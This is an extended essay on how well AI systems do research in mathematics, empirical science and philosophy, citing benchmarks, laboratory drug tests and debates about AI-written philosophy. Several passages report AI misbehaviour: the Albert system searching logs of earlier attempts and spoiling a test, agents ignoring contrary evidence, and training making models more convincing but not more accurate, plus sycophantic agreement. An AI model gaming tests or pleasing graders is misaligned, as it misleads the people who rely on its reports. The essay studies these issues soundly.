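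OpenAI's batch of ten results in August came with no such figures. Frank Calegari, a number theorist who blogs as Persiflage, passed on a rumour that the company had tried about 500 problems to get them, which would be a success rate of 2%. He found the number believable but didn't know how good the source was (Persiflage, 2026, *OpenAI, updated*). A reader pointed out that the company was also said to have plenty of unreleased results, which would make the true rate higher.

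Single projects also involve many failures. In its first session on the Riemann hypothesis, Sumner's version of Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When Sumner told it to try again, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half. The copies ran thousands of numerical checks and refereed one another's work before they found the new bound.

A success rate of 6% would be astonishing for a mathematician working through famous open problems, but it is low enough to matter for anyone who needs one particular problem solved. Someone who would be happy with any of 4,000 answers can discard the failures, provided that checking takes little work. If every attempt in October cost between $100 and $1,000, as Leech and colleagues estimate for the successful ones, the whole exercise cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 for each claimed full solution. This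 is the kind of trade that the forum commenter had in mind. The figures are only a rough guide, because the failed attempts may have used more computing than the successful ones.

The denominator leaves out the work of choosing the problems. Someone had already found each one interesting and stated it precisely, and other people had usually ruled out the approaches that don't work. The collection also favoured problems with short, definite answers. Physics World points out that posing good problems takes a broader set of skills than solving them. In the same article, from May, Bloom said that as far as he knew AI had done nothing interesting in category theory, a very abstract field. François Charton, who develops AI for mathematics at the company Axiom, called building new theories "completely out of reach right now". Models improved a great deal between May and October, but Xie searched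 after the October release and still found no theory of that kind.

Human help is difficult to measure too. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the system produced the mathematical arguments for the company's August results and that staff helped to prepare the manuscripts and Lean proofs. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), Calegari can't tell how much of Levent Alpöge's success with the Riemann hypothesis came from skill in guiding AI and how much from better models and more computing, but he supposes that it was some of both. A researcher outside these companies could find out how much the human help mattered only by trying the same problems with the same model.

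### Two readings of the record

Quasi-Riemann turned out not to need the new concepts that experts had thought it would. One explanation is that recombining known ideas can prove more than anybody realised, because the existing literature contains the pieces of proofs of a great many open conjectures, and no one person knows all the pieces. The other is that this problem, and the others that AI solved, needed less novelty than they seemed to. Mathematicians may have been bad at telling which problems needed a new concept and which needed only somebody who knew both halves of the answer.

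Both readings fit the problems already solved, but they lead to different predictions about the rest. OpenAI's release has no result for more than 3,600 problems from its October run. If recombining existing concepts is enough for a very wide range of problems, stronger models should keep solving them that way, including problems that look nothing like the earlier successes. If the systems have mostly solved problems that needed little novelty, their progress should slow down and leave a core of problems that can be solved only with new definitions.

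A slowdown alone would be ambiguous, because the remaining problems could just be longer. To help interpret one, a panel of specialists could mark which problems they think need a new concept before the next large run, and seal their answers. If the models then solved 10% of the problems in each group, either recombination is enough for both groups, or the specialists can't tell which problems need a new concept. To decide between these explanations, someone would have to read the solutions and check whether the proofs in the "new concept" group contain definitions the argument depends on, as Cook's pigeonhole proof does. A company could make this test possible at little extra cost by publishing its failures along with its successes.

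Removing a concept from a model would be a more direct experiment. Quasi-Riemann depends on the symmetry that Kubota and Patterson worked out in the 1970s. Researchers could try to give a strong model everything else in the proof while withholding their theory and whatever came from it. If the model rediscovered the symmetry, it would have done more than recombine known ideas. If it failed without the theory and succeeded with it, the proof depended on an idea that people had already supplied. The practical obstacles are the same as in the proposed experiment with angular momentum.

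The slowest evidence would come from whether mathematicians adopt concepts that AI systems introduce. Charton's kind of breakthrough, a new framework, shows its value when people adopt it and it keeps turning up in different branches of mathematics. A definition that an AI system wrote in October is too recent to be judged that way. In a few years, though, it should be possible to count how many of the concepts used in ordinary papers first came from an AI system.

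## Empirical research: hypotheses, experiments and unfamiliar laws

Most scientists have nothing like a proof checker to reject an AI system's bad attempts. They have to test a hypothesis by experiment, which can take months, and noise or a faulty instrument can make a false hypothesis look true. Even a good result covers only the conditions tested.

Suppose a force between two objects falls with distance r as 1/rᵖ, and a researcher wants to find p. Measuring the force F at two distances, one k times the other, gives

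p = log(F(r)/F(kr)) / log k.

If p is really 1.5 but each measurement can be off by 5%, then doubling the distance could give any estimate of p from about 1.36 to 1.64. Making the distance 100 times greater narrows the range to about 1.48 to 1.52, if the instrument can measure a force 1,000 times weaker just as accurately. So a well-chosen experiment can make up for noise. But neither experiment will help much if the force also depends on something the researcher hasn't thought of varying, which may not have a name yet.

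Premise 3, that nothing can make up for learning novel concepts poorly, is more plausible in science than in mathematics, because even a system that thinks 100 times faster than a person has to wait for experiments to finish.

### Laws that no textbook contains

A language model is trained on a great deal of physics, so it may recall a law instead of discovering it. Researchers can prevent this by inventing the laws. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) changes the operators or exponents in 12 known laws, so that gravity might fall as 1/r^1.5 instead of 1/r². This produces 108 altered laws, each placed in three settings, for 324 tasks. In the simplest setting, the model chooses values for the variables and receives the law's output. In the others, the law is one of several linked equations, and the model has to work out its effect from the output of the whole system.

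GPT-5 did best of the 11 models, finding the right form of the law in 75.9% of tasks. It scored about 90% on the easiest tasks but only 40.3% on the hardest laws in the most complex systems. These scores are from 2025 models and are out of date, but the way the models failed is still informative. The smaller GPT-5-mini lost 12% to 16% of its accuracy at a noise level of only 0.0001. Letting the stronger models run code slightly lowered their scores, and Zheng and colleagues suspect that they fitted a formula that was good enough and stopped looking for the right one.

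*NewtonBench* gives the model the variables that matter. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) removes most of that help. It has 22 simulated worlds of moving particles, some with forces that change over time and some with particles hidden from the model. The model places test particles, receives noisy records of their paths, and submits an explanation in words and a program that predicts the motion. It has to do well on both to pass.

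| Model | Worlds passed, one attempt | Worlds passed at least once in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.5 (best model with downloadable weights) | 4.5% | 9.1% |

GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions, but its explanations were no better than Opus 4.7's. Wiemann and colleagues think GPT-5.5 tended to settle on a law early and adjust the numbers in it instead of reconsidering the law itself. Both models failed mostly on worlds with hidden structure, such as an extra dimension, three kinds of particle, or unseen particles that act like dark matter.

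The models failed to consider dark matter when nobody had suggested it. The concept can't have been new to them, because their training data certainly covered it. Other studies have found a similar gap between stating a concept and using it, and learning new concepts faster wouldn't necessarily close that gap.

Repeated attempts nearly doubled the success rate of Opus 4.7, but a researcher benefits only if someone or something can identify the successful attempt. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) tests models on real data from 118 problems in ongoing research, where the goal is to find a formula that predicts new observations better than the published one. Models sometimes succeeded, but they didn't consistently choose the best of their own candidate formulas.

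### Albert's five worlds

Physics is an easy subject for such tests because its laws are short equations. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (June 2026) described a broader test at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of high-risk research. Their system, Albert, explores five virtual worlds based on chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. About five invented rules govern each world, and ordinary scientific intuition can be misleading there.

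Albert runs one language model in several roles. An Explorer makes the first observations with the world's three to six instruments. A Theorist then proposes competing hypotheses and experiments, a Director picks one to test, and a Technician carries out the test. They repeat this until the Director decides to submit a theory or 24 hours have passed. A fifth role, the Chronicler, summarises old records when they become too long for the model's context.

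Rowstron and Chadha tested models from the GPT and Gemini families, starting with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found a large improvement over the previous six months. The two newest models were good at different things:

| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relationships | All rules but one | All rules |
| Chemistry | 5 of 5 rules | 2 of 5 rules |
| Ecology, physics and genetics | At most 3 of 5 in each | At most 3 of 5 in each |

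In each of the last three worlds, there were rules that no model found. The scores are also generous, because they count only the best of three runs and don't penalise false rules. A model that found three rules in one run and one rule in each of the other two would score three. A scientist in a world with unknown laws would have the theories from all three runs and no answer key to check them against.

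Some of Albert's failures had little to do with forming hypotheses. In early runs, it looked for the logs of previous attempts and tried to use their results. Rowstron and Chadha consider this reasonable behaviour for a system looking for evidence, but it ruined the test, so they cut off access to the logs.

A separate task gave more evidence of how models plan experiments. In it, Albert mixed 40 compounds to make the best possible material. The measurements were noisy, and each experiment after the first 15 lowered the score. When they could write code, the Gemini models often built huge optimisation programs that ran out of time or memory. Gemini 3.1 made the best materials on average, but needed about 159 experiments per run, against about 35 for GPT-5.4. In a real laboratory, the extra 124 experiments could easily matter more than a slightly better material. Giving the models code or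 notes on past strategies didn't reliably raise their scores.

### Choosing experiments or only watching

Whether a system learns a rule from few examples depends partly on who chooses the examples. *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (Geng, Arumugam and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o could infer three kinds of hidden rule: short programs that process lists, rules for generating strings of letters, and an equation for how much someone values a bundle of goods. In some trials, the model received only randomly chosen examples. In others, it started with ten random examples and could then query cases of its own.

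One hidden rule produced strings such as AAABBBCCCCCC and AAAABBBBCCCCCCCC. Two descriptions fit both strings:

- There are as many Bs as As, and twice as many Cs.
- There are as many Cs as there are As and Bs together.

The string ABBBCCCC fits only the second description. GPT-4o tested it, found that the rule didn't allow it, and concluded that the numbers of As and Bs had to be equal.

An ideal learner could have got most of the way there by watching. Geng and colleagues compared the model with Bayesian inference, which updates the probability of each possible rule according to

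P(rule | data) ∝ P(data | rule) × P(rule).

Under the second description, a string with six Cs has five possibilities, from one A and five Bs to five As and one B. A string with eight Cs has seven. If each string's possibilities were equally likely, both strings would have equal numbers of As and Bs only one time in 35. Seeing the two strings therefore multiplies the odds of the first description over the second by 35.

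GPT-4o made poor use of this sort of evidence. When it only observed examples, it stopped improving after about ten, while the Bayesian method kept improving up to 100. Choosing its own questions helped it on all three kinds of rule, but it still didn't match the Bayesian method.

When Geng and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same questions and answers as ready-made data, it did worse than when it had asked the questions itself. Psychologists have found the same in people. Part of the benefit seems to come from testing one's own current hypothesis, and not only from asking more informative questions. This could be a problem for research systems that divide the work among several agents, because an agent that only reads another's results may learn less from them.

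GPT-4o is an old model, and none of the hidden rules involved noise. But *DiscoverPhysics* made a similar comparison with newer models. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both did better with experiments they chose than with random ones. Choosing their own experiments made little difference for the open-weight models.

### Noticing that something is odd

In all these tests, the model is told that there is a law to find, but scientists often have to notice for themselves that something needs explaining. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, tested whether models can do this in a simulated room containing balls and boxes. They changed one law in 14 of the 15 versions of the room. In one version, heavier objects fall more slowly, and in another, two balls float upwards when close together. The prompt asked the model only to explore freely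 and report what it learned.

A run counted as a discovery if the report stated the whole law correctly and the model's experiments supported every claim in it. GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 7 of 42 runs (16.7%), and the other 11 models made none.

Astra could run very good experiments. In one room, a red ball and a blue ball changed colour when they collided, and changed back when they collided again. They might have been swapping colours, or each might have been flipping between red and blue. To find out which, Astra collided two red balls, which would both stay red if they were swapping and both turn blue if they were flipping. Both stayed red, which fit swapping.

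It usually failed by stopping too soon. Almost all its reports were well supported, but only 19% gave the complete law. In one run, it found that two red balls attracted each other, but not how the force depended on distance or whether the force applied to other red balls. It used about 40 turns whether Yang and colleagues allowed 100 or 500. Telling it to look for altered laws and giving it a clue raised its discoveries to only 12 of 42.

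Claude Opus 5 had the opposite problem, because it identified the law as often as Astra made discoveries, but all its reports failed the test of evidence. One unsupported claim could make a report fail, and another OpenAI model judged the reports. Nobody tested people on the same rooms, so it is unclear how low 16.7% is.

The result is still striking given Astra's near-perfect score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. A player that completes a level of a game learns that its theory is good enough to continue. The simulated room is more like most research in that it gives no such signal, so the model has to judge for itself whether its theory is complete.

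Models can also detect evidence and fail to act on it. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers altered biological data so that it no longer supported the official answer. Agents running on Claude models still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit. They often detected that the supporting evidence was missing but kept their original answers, and many kept them even when the data supported the opposite conclusion. Wiemann and colleagues cite a study of eight scientific fields in which agents ignored evidence in 68% of their reasoning records and revised their conclusions after a refutation in only 26%.

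An agent that ignores the data will often be right about familiar biology, because its expectations come from the literature, but it will be wrong in the cases where an experiment would have taught scientists something. This supports a version of premise 2 that is more about revising beliefs than about learning from few examples.

### Problems from real research

Invented worlds have known answers, but they are much simpler than real science. *AInstein* (Mishra and colleagues) instead used 1,214 papers from a 2025 machine learning conference. One model turned each paper's summary into a problem with the solution left out. Another proposed a solution and revised it in response to criticism, without searching the literature. The best model succeeded on more than 70% of the problems but matched the published solution on at most about 19%.

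Mishra and colleagues take the difference as evidence that the models were solving problems and not just recalling answers. It shows that the models weren't usually recalling that particular paper, but a solution can differ from the published one and still be old. In one example, the published solution used an idea from neuroscience, while the models suggested standard statistical methods. Their suggestion would count as a success even though it didn't match the paper.

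"Succeeded" also means only that an AI judge found the proposal feasible and complete. With a different judge, the best model's success rate rose from 74% to 84%. In a separate blind comparison, 20 AI researchers rated the models' solutions better than the published ones at solving the problem in 73.5% of the cases where they had a preference, and more original in 65.2%. But the researchers agreed with one another only slightly more than expected by chance, and nobody implemented any of the proposals, so a plausible plan would have scored just as well even if it failed when first tried.

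The models in *AInstein* did worst when a solution required an analogy from another field. One paper made AI agents faster by borrowing speculative execution from processor design, where a chip guesses what it will need to do next and starts early. The models instead suggested routine improvements, such as storing results for reuse. Several of the mathematical proofs of 2026 did depend on distant connections, but they came from much stronger models.

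*Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested some of the models' proposals by computation. Its Scientific Discovery Evaluation has 1,125 questions from 43 kinds of research task in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics, along with eight larger projects. In the projects, a model proposes a hypothesis, a program evaluates it, and the model tries again.

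Models' scores on the questions poorly predicted their performance on some of the projects. No model was good at predicting the properties of transition metal complexes, which are molecules built around a metal atom. Yet three models, asked to find the complex whose electrons shift most easily in an electric field, found the best of 1.37 million candidates within 100 suggestions. In contrast, the models answered questions about individual reactions well, but their multi-step plans for making a molecule often contained invalid molecules or reactions, and they failed to beat older specialised software.

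Song and colleagues attribute the success with metal complexes partly to serendipity and partly to a good sense of where to search. The program that scored each suggestion must also have helped a great deal, because the models could propose a complex and get its score without having to predict its properties. Proving theorems with Lean is similar in this respect. The project supports the idea that quick trial and error can make up for weak knowledge, but only where a reliable simulation exists.

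Using several models to check one another is a weaker substitute. Four leading models from different companies answered 22 questions about making porous materials called metal–organic frameworks, and all made the same mistake on four of them. Song and colleagues think the models share weaknesses because they learned from similar data, so a majority vote would often confirm the error.

### Ideas that worked in the laboratory

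By 2025 scientists had started to test AI hypotheses on living cells. Three of the better-known cases involved finding a new use for an existing drug.

In May 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse announced that its AI system Robin had proposed ripasudil as a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin suggested helping cells at the back of the eye clear debris and chose drugs that might do this. FutureHouse's scientists ran the experiments and Robin analysed the results, which showed that ripasudil helped the cells do so. The team said nobody had proposed the drug for this disease before. But doctors in Japan already used it for glaucoma, and other researchers had studied similar drugs in the same type of cell.

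In October, Google and Yale University described a language model trained on the activity of genes in individual cells. The model simulated the effects of more than 4,000 drugs to find one that would make tumour cells more visible to the immune system, but only where a weak immune signal was already present. It picked silmitasertib, an experimental cancer drug. Scientists at Yale tested the drug on a kind of human cell that the model had not seen in training. The drug did nothing alone, but combining it with a low dose of interferon, an immune signal, made the cells display about 50% more of the molecules that make them visible to the immune system. Researchers already knew that the drug's target affects the immune system, but the team found no earlier report of this effect.

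In the third case, Google's AI co-scientist suggested three types of drug for liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue. Gary Peltz's group at Stanford University tested them on lab-grown human liver tissue. Two of the three types reduced the scarring, while two drugs that Peltz had chosen himself did not. This proposal was the least original of the three cases. One outside specialist told *New Scientist* that the drugs were already well known to act against fibrosis.

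These experiments show that AI systems can choose hypotheses worth testing. The systems did so by recombination, since each proposal connected a known drug with a disease or effect that scientists could already describe. People still did all the laboratory work, and none of the experiments shows that a drug helps patients.

### What the co-scientist had already read

Another result from the co-scientist was among the cases that readers disputed on LessWrong in 2025. It came from a test early that year by José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London, who study pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria by exploiting viruses. This DNA builds its own protein shell but needs a virus's tail to get into a new cell. The team wanted to know how the same DNA could turn up in very different species of bacteria. Their unpublished experiments showed that the shells can pick up tails from viruses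 that infect different species. The co-scientist ranked essentially this explanation first.

Penadés was astonished, because the answer wasn't public. But his team had published a related finding in 2023, that the DNA steals tails from viruses, and had given it to the system. Sceptics pointed to this finding. The remaining step was to suggest that the tails could come from viruses of other species. Penadés himself later said that the pieces had all been published separately and that the system had put them together.

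So the full hypothesis was new to the literature, but it was a short step from the material the system had been given. Judging novelty means asking how large the step was as well as whether anyone had already written down the answer. Penadés found the step hard, but its difficulty is hard to assess in hindsight and because he chose which paper to supply. A better test would give the system an unanswered question, record everything it receives, and have outside specialists rate the originality of its hypotheses before anyone runs the experiments.

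The scientists worked on the problem for a decade, and they spent several of those years proving that the answer was right. The AI co-scientist did not do this, although news reports said it had solved the problem in two days.

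## Philosophical research

Philosophers usually can't settle a question by experiment, as the scientists at Imperial could, and most of their arguments don't suit a proof checker either. If AI systems make up for their weaknesses mainly where people can easily check the results, philosophy should be one of the hardest subjects for them. But some kinds of philosophical work are much easier to check than others.

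| Task | How far others can check it | Does it need a concept nobody has stated? |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing an argument | A computer can check the logic, and readers can compare the premises with the text | Rarely |
| Finding a counterexample | Mostly, by reading it | Rarely |
| Drawing a distinction | Examples can show that two things differ, but not that the difference matters | Sometimes |
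| Proposing a new concept | Hardly at all until people have tried using it | Yes |
| Judging whether a position is worth holding | Only by weighing arguments that experts weigh differently | Often not |

Reconstructing an argument has already led a machine to a discovery. Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo reported in 2016 that an automatic prover had found an inconsistency in Kurt Gödel's argument, in notes from 1970, that God exists. Gödel defined a thing's essence roughly as a property that entails all its other properties, but he forgot to require that the thing have the property. Nothing can be different from itself, so "being different from itself" entails every property, and by Gödel's definition it is an essence of everything. His other axioms imply that something has this essence, which is a contradiction. Dana Scott's better-known version avoids the inconsistency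 by including the missing requirement.

A good distinction is harder to assess. Philosophers had mostly assumed that a truth is necessary exactly when people can know it without observation. In his 1970 lectures, Saul Kripke argued that "water is H₂O" could not have been false, although chemists had to discover it. The example separates being necessary from being knowable without observation, but only for readers who agree that nothing but H₂O could have been water.

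New concepts take even longer to evaluate. In 2007 Miranda Fricker described testimonial injustice, which happens when a listener's prejudice makes them believe a speaker less than they should. Her definition uses only familiar words, but it took other people years of work to show how useful the concept was.

Judging a philosophical position often requires no new concepts. Philosophers who disagree about utilitarianism, for example, mostly know the same arguments. So if AI systems turn out to be bad at judging positions, that won't support premise 1, that research requires learning novel concepts from few examples.

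AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* instead argues that deriving new conceptual schemes is central to philosophical thinking. If so, premise 1 is true of philosophy almost by definition. But one of the most influential philosophy papers of the last century introduces no new concept.

### Gettier's counterexamples

In 1963 Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper about the definition of knowledge. On the account he attacked, a person S knows that P exactly when

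1. P is true,
2. S believes that P, and
3. S is justified in believing that P.

In one of Gettier's two cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and by chance he also has ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and justified, but it doesn't seem to be knowledge.

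The account of knowledge as justified true belief is meant to cover every case, so one exception refutes it. A reader can confirm that Smith's belief in Gettier's example meets all three conditions, given that people can have good reasons for a false belief and can reason from it to further justified beliefs. No program can verify the remaining step, the judgement that Smith lacks knowledge. Most philosophers share that judgement, though, and in 2017 Edouard Machery and colleagues reported that people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States also tend to make it.

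### The replacement accounts

One early repair added a fourth condition, that S must not have reasoned from anything false. This excludes Smith, who relied on the false belief that Jones would get the job. But suppose Henry drives through a district full of barn façades and happens to look at the only real barn. He believes that it is a barn, without relying on any false premise. Many philosophers deny that he knows this, but others disagree.

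Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that someone knows a claim only if they would not have believed it had it been false. By this condition, neither Smith nor Henry has knowledge, because Smith would still have believed his conclusion if he had had nine coins, and Henry would have been fooled by a façade. But the condition also has the odd consequence that someone can know that they have hands without knowing that they aren't a handless brain in a vat, since a brain in a vat would also believe that it wasn't one. Nozick accepted this, but most philosophers consider it a serious drawback.

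No reader can check whether Nozick was right to accept it. An account that handles a hundred cases may fail the next, and may still be worth keeping if its rivals do worse. Nozick's account also relied on theories of what would have been true in other circumstances, which philosophers made precise only after Gettier's paper. So the replacements needed newer concepts and harder judgements than Gettier's paper did.

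Counterexamples to accounts of knowledge became easy to produce in 1994, when Linda Zagzebski gave a recipe for them. It starts with a justified belief that is false through bad luck, then adds good luck that makes the belief true. The recipe works against any account whose conditions can all hold for a false belief. A language model could follow it thousands of times, but philosophers already have plenty of such cases. *Conceptual Engineering*, a post on LessWrong, goes further and rejects the assumption that concepts have necessary and sufficient conditions. It recommends designing better concepts instead, but that work is much harder to check than a counterexample.

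### Counterexamples in bulk

In *AI for Philosophy*, the philosopher and computer scientist David Strohmaier (2026) still expects a great deal from AI working at scale. He points out that a question in metaphysics may depend on work in semantics, epistemology or physics. AI agents could find the relevant claims in all these fields, formalise published theories in bulk and use software to look for counterexamples. He thinks this requires only the limited inventiveness that AI has already shown, and that more computing power would improve the results. This resembles the method the forum commenter proposed for mathematics.

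Strohmaier considers decision theory, axiomatic metaphysics and formal epistemology the most promising areas. That seems right, because a theory in these areas is often a list of axioms, and a contradiction among them would be as decisive as the one in Gödel's notes. In other areas, he expects AI to work out which combinations of views people could reasonably settle on. That would be useful, but someone would still have to choose among those combinations. He also acknowledges that there is no well-documented case yet of an AI system solving a philosophical problem.

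Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are building a system for this kind of work. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes a prototype called Pensatura, which records the premises of each argument and an explicit claim about how they support the conclusion. Other arguments can challenge that claim, and Lean checks the arguments the system has formalised. This makes the logic easier to check, but Lean can't determine whether a premise is true.

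### What tests have found

There is little evidence about the quality of AI philosophy. The best-known blind comparison, from 2023, is now mainly of historical interest. Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser fine-tuned GPT-3 on the writings of Daniel Dennett, then put ten questions to both the model and Dennett. For each question, experts on Dennett's work tried to pick out his answer from five, four of which were the model's. They succeeded 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. *From Text to Discovery*, a 2026 review, counts this among studies suggesting that such models can write texts comparable to those of professional philosophers. But the study tested how well the model could imitate Dennett, which it might do without producing a good new argument.

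*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which ordinary Americans rated GPT-4o's moral advice slightly above that of the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* ethics column. The ratings measured perceived expertise, and philosophers might have judged the advice differently. The 2026 paper also cites a benchmark on which models still had trouble with moral reasoning when scored against human-written rubrics. Its own tests suggest that how models are asked matters a lot, because even some small models did well under better conditions.

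Judging arguments is closer to what philosophers do. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) found that newer and larger models were generally better at it than older and smaller ones from the same company. For example, GPT-5 beat GPT-4.1, and Claude Opus 4 beat Claude Opus 3. The result could have been different, because safety training might have made models worse at questioning widely accepted ideas. Showing the models a few examples prevented only some of their failures. These comparisons show that models are improving, but they don't measure how close the models are to a good philosopher.

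Philosophers' standards may also shift. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) reports on a three-year study by Yibo Meng and colleagues, in which 16 philosophy scholars assessed anonymised answers and gave interviews. As the scholars became more familiar with AI, they increasingly recognised its formal competence but narrowed what they counted as genuine philosophical thinking. They may have changed their criteria to keep excluding AI, or they may have learned from experience which abilities matter. Sixteen people are too few to say much about the profession, and the study measured their judgements rather than the quality of the answers.

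Better evidence may come soon from Goodsell and Thornley's *AI Philosophy Competition*, which offers $11,000 in prizes for essays written mainly by AI. Entrants also report how they produced their essays. The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and at least ten other philosophers. Entries closed on October 31, 2026, and the results are due at the end of January. They should show what philosophers think of the best AI essays, but not how those essays compare with human ones.

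A larger blind comparison would be hard to run because expert readers can often recognise AI prose even with the names removed. Strohmaier recently reviewed a computer science paper and recognised it as AI-written from its endless sentences and poor sense of proportion. Rewriting all the texts in one style would hide such signs, but it would also change the word choices, and choosing words carefully is part of philosophical work.

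### Papers that passed review

In August 2026 the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article written mostly by Claude. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein compares his role to a heavy-handed PhD supervisor's. He supplied the thesis, narrowed the topic, developed some of the arguments, edited the text and corrected errors, while Claude did the rest. The article shows that AI can do much of the work of writing a publishable paper once a person has decided which position is worth defending.

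The journal then banned AI-authored content. Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* quotes part of its reasoning, which is that journals both share knowledge and identify talented researchers. There are many other ways to share knowledge, but few to identify talent. This is a reason to exclude AI papers even if they are good.

Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026) gives an estimate by Maximilian Noichl of Utrecht University that 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance. The figure depends on the detection software and on how many false alarms it allows, and assistance can mean anything from polishing sentences to writing the argument. Weinberg notes in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* (2026) that some referees now use AI to write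 their reports, so passing review is not a very reliable sign of quality here either.

Philosophers who have used the models of 2026 or read their output give mixed accounts. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, ranks the models' answers below those of PhD students and above those of most undergraduates. Seth Lazar says that the models can produce a "superficially-plausible philosophy paper" from a single prompt, according to Weinberg's report on a new Oxford series (2026). Strohmaier finds that they tend to dwell on minor technical points. Dan Kaufman objects to the whole practice of doing philosophy with AI. He complains on Leiter Reports (2026) that philosophers with dozens of colleagues prefer to work "alone in a room with Claude or ChatGPT", and so lose the conversation that he considers essential to philosophy.

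Schwitzgebel prefers human authors for a different reason. In *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (Daily Nous, 2026), he argues that a respected colleague's effort to find the right words is evidence that the result deserves attention. An author who merely approves what a model wrote provides less evidence. This matters more in philosophy than in mathematics, where a proof checker can verify a proof regardless of who wrote it. The argument applies only to present models, since a model's authorship would also become evidence if it built up a long record of good papers.

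### Wei Dai's argument

Such a record would require people to recognise good philosophy, and Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, doubts that they can do this easily. Dai's *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024) compares philosophy with drawing hands, which early AI image generators did badly. Hands were difficult partly because the training data contained few good examples. But anyone can see when a hand has six fingers, developers can photograph more hands, and people understand how hands work. Good examples are also scarce in philosophy, which has none of these advantages. Nobody has a good explicit account of what makes philosophy good, so developers can't easily train a model to produce it or check whether they have succeeded.

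One commenter distinguished two versions of the problem: good philosophy might exist in the training data but be hard to find, or people might not agree on what is good, so nobody could assemble a collection of it. Dai gives some credence to both. In the discussion of Dai's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, another commenter imagined a model answering a question about truth first in the style of Jacques Derrida, then in the style of a philosopher who values evidence and logic. Followers of each tradition would dismiss the other answer as bad philosophy, and a model trained on one group's ratings would learn that group's standards.

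Dai's argument is strongest for new concepts and for judging positions. It is weaker for counterexamples, because philosophers recognised Gettier's cases almost as easily as people notice a sixth finger on a hand. Philosophers also teach students without an explicit theory of good philosophy, by marking essays and objecting to arguments, and the same method might work for models.

### Conceptual fluidity

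On another view, from an online discussion of AI's mathematical results, checking matters less because progress in mathematics also comes mainly from new qualitative concepts, which language models lack the "conceptual fluidity" to form. Practice is easier in a formal subject, but on this view it doesn't supply the ideas. A Go program can discover new patterns by playing itself endlessly, but a model preparing for research would have to discover in training the ideas that some future problem will need, which would mean doing much of the research in advance.

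The proofs of 2026 are evidence against the claim that formality matters little. Claude did much of the hardest work in the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and no AI system has done anything comparable in philosophy. But formality may not be the only reason for this difference, because mathematicians already had thousands of precisely stated problems, and recombining known ideas was enough to solve many of them.

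Mathematical definitions would be a better test, because a definition can be shown to be useful if it shortens proofs, as Cook's did for the pigeonhole principle. If AI systems start producing many such definitions but still no useful philosophical concepts, the obstacle in philosophy is more likely to be the difficulty of checking concepts. If they produce neither, it becomes more plausible that they lack conceptual fluidity in both fields. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) describes Williamson's view that philosophy is a science of the same broad type as mathematics. On that view, it would be surprising if progress in one never carried over to the other.

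### Training on expert judgement

The main reply to Dai is that models can learn from experts' judgements even if nobody can state the principles behind them. Bentham's Bulldog proposes that philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, regardless of whether the graders agree with the conclusions, and that developers use the grades to improve the systems. Each improved generation would then grade the next. This relies on people being better at recognising good philosophy than at producing it. For example, many people can see that Derek Parfit was an excellent philosopher without being able to match him.

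Models learn to please their graders. Suppose an essay's score is its true quality plus a bonus for features that only please the grader, such as confident prose. If the two parts are independent and have the same distribution, an essay that scores 2 points above average is, on average, only 1 point above average in true quality. Training can make this worse, because the model learns to raise whichever part is easier.

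Jiaxin Wen and colleagues measured the effect in 2024, using reading and programming questions with known answers. Training on human feedback made a model more convincing but no more accurate. People's rate of approving wrong answers rose by 24% on the reading questions and 18% on the programming ones. The researchers could detect this only because they knew the right answers, but a philosopher grading an essay on free will doesn't. The graders would also have a harder task than Parfit's readers did, because the model, unlike Parfit, would have been trained to win their approval.

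Weinberg (2026), in *Mini-Heap*, links to a critic who calls ChatGPT a bad Bayesian because, in conversation, it tends to agree with counterarguments without evaluating whether they are better than expected. If someone can find a plausible objection to 90% of false positions and 80% of true ones, hearing such an objection should raise a person's confidence that a position is false from 50% to only about 53%. A model that gives up its position after so small a change has learned to be agreeable.

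*Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) tests for this by having a model state its view, presenting it with a philosophical challenge and then a counterargument from a rival authority, and asking whether it has changed its mind. But good philosophers sometimes change their minds too, so a more informative test would use arguments that experts had already rated and check whether the model changes its view more in response to the better ones.

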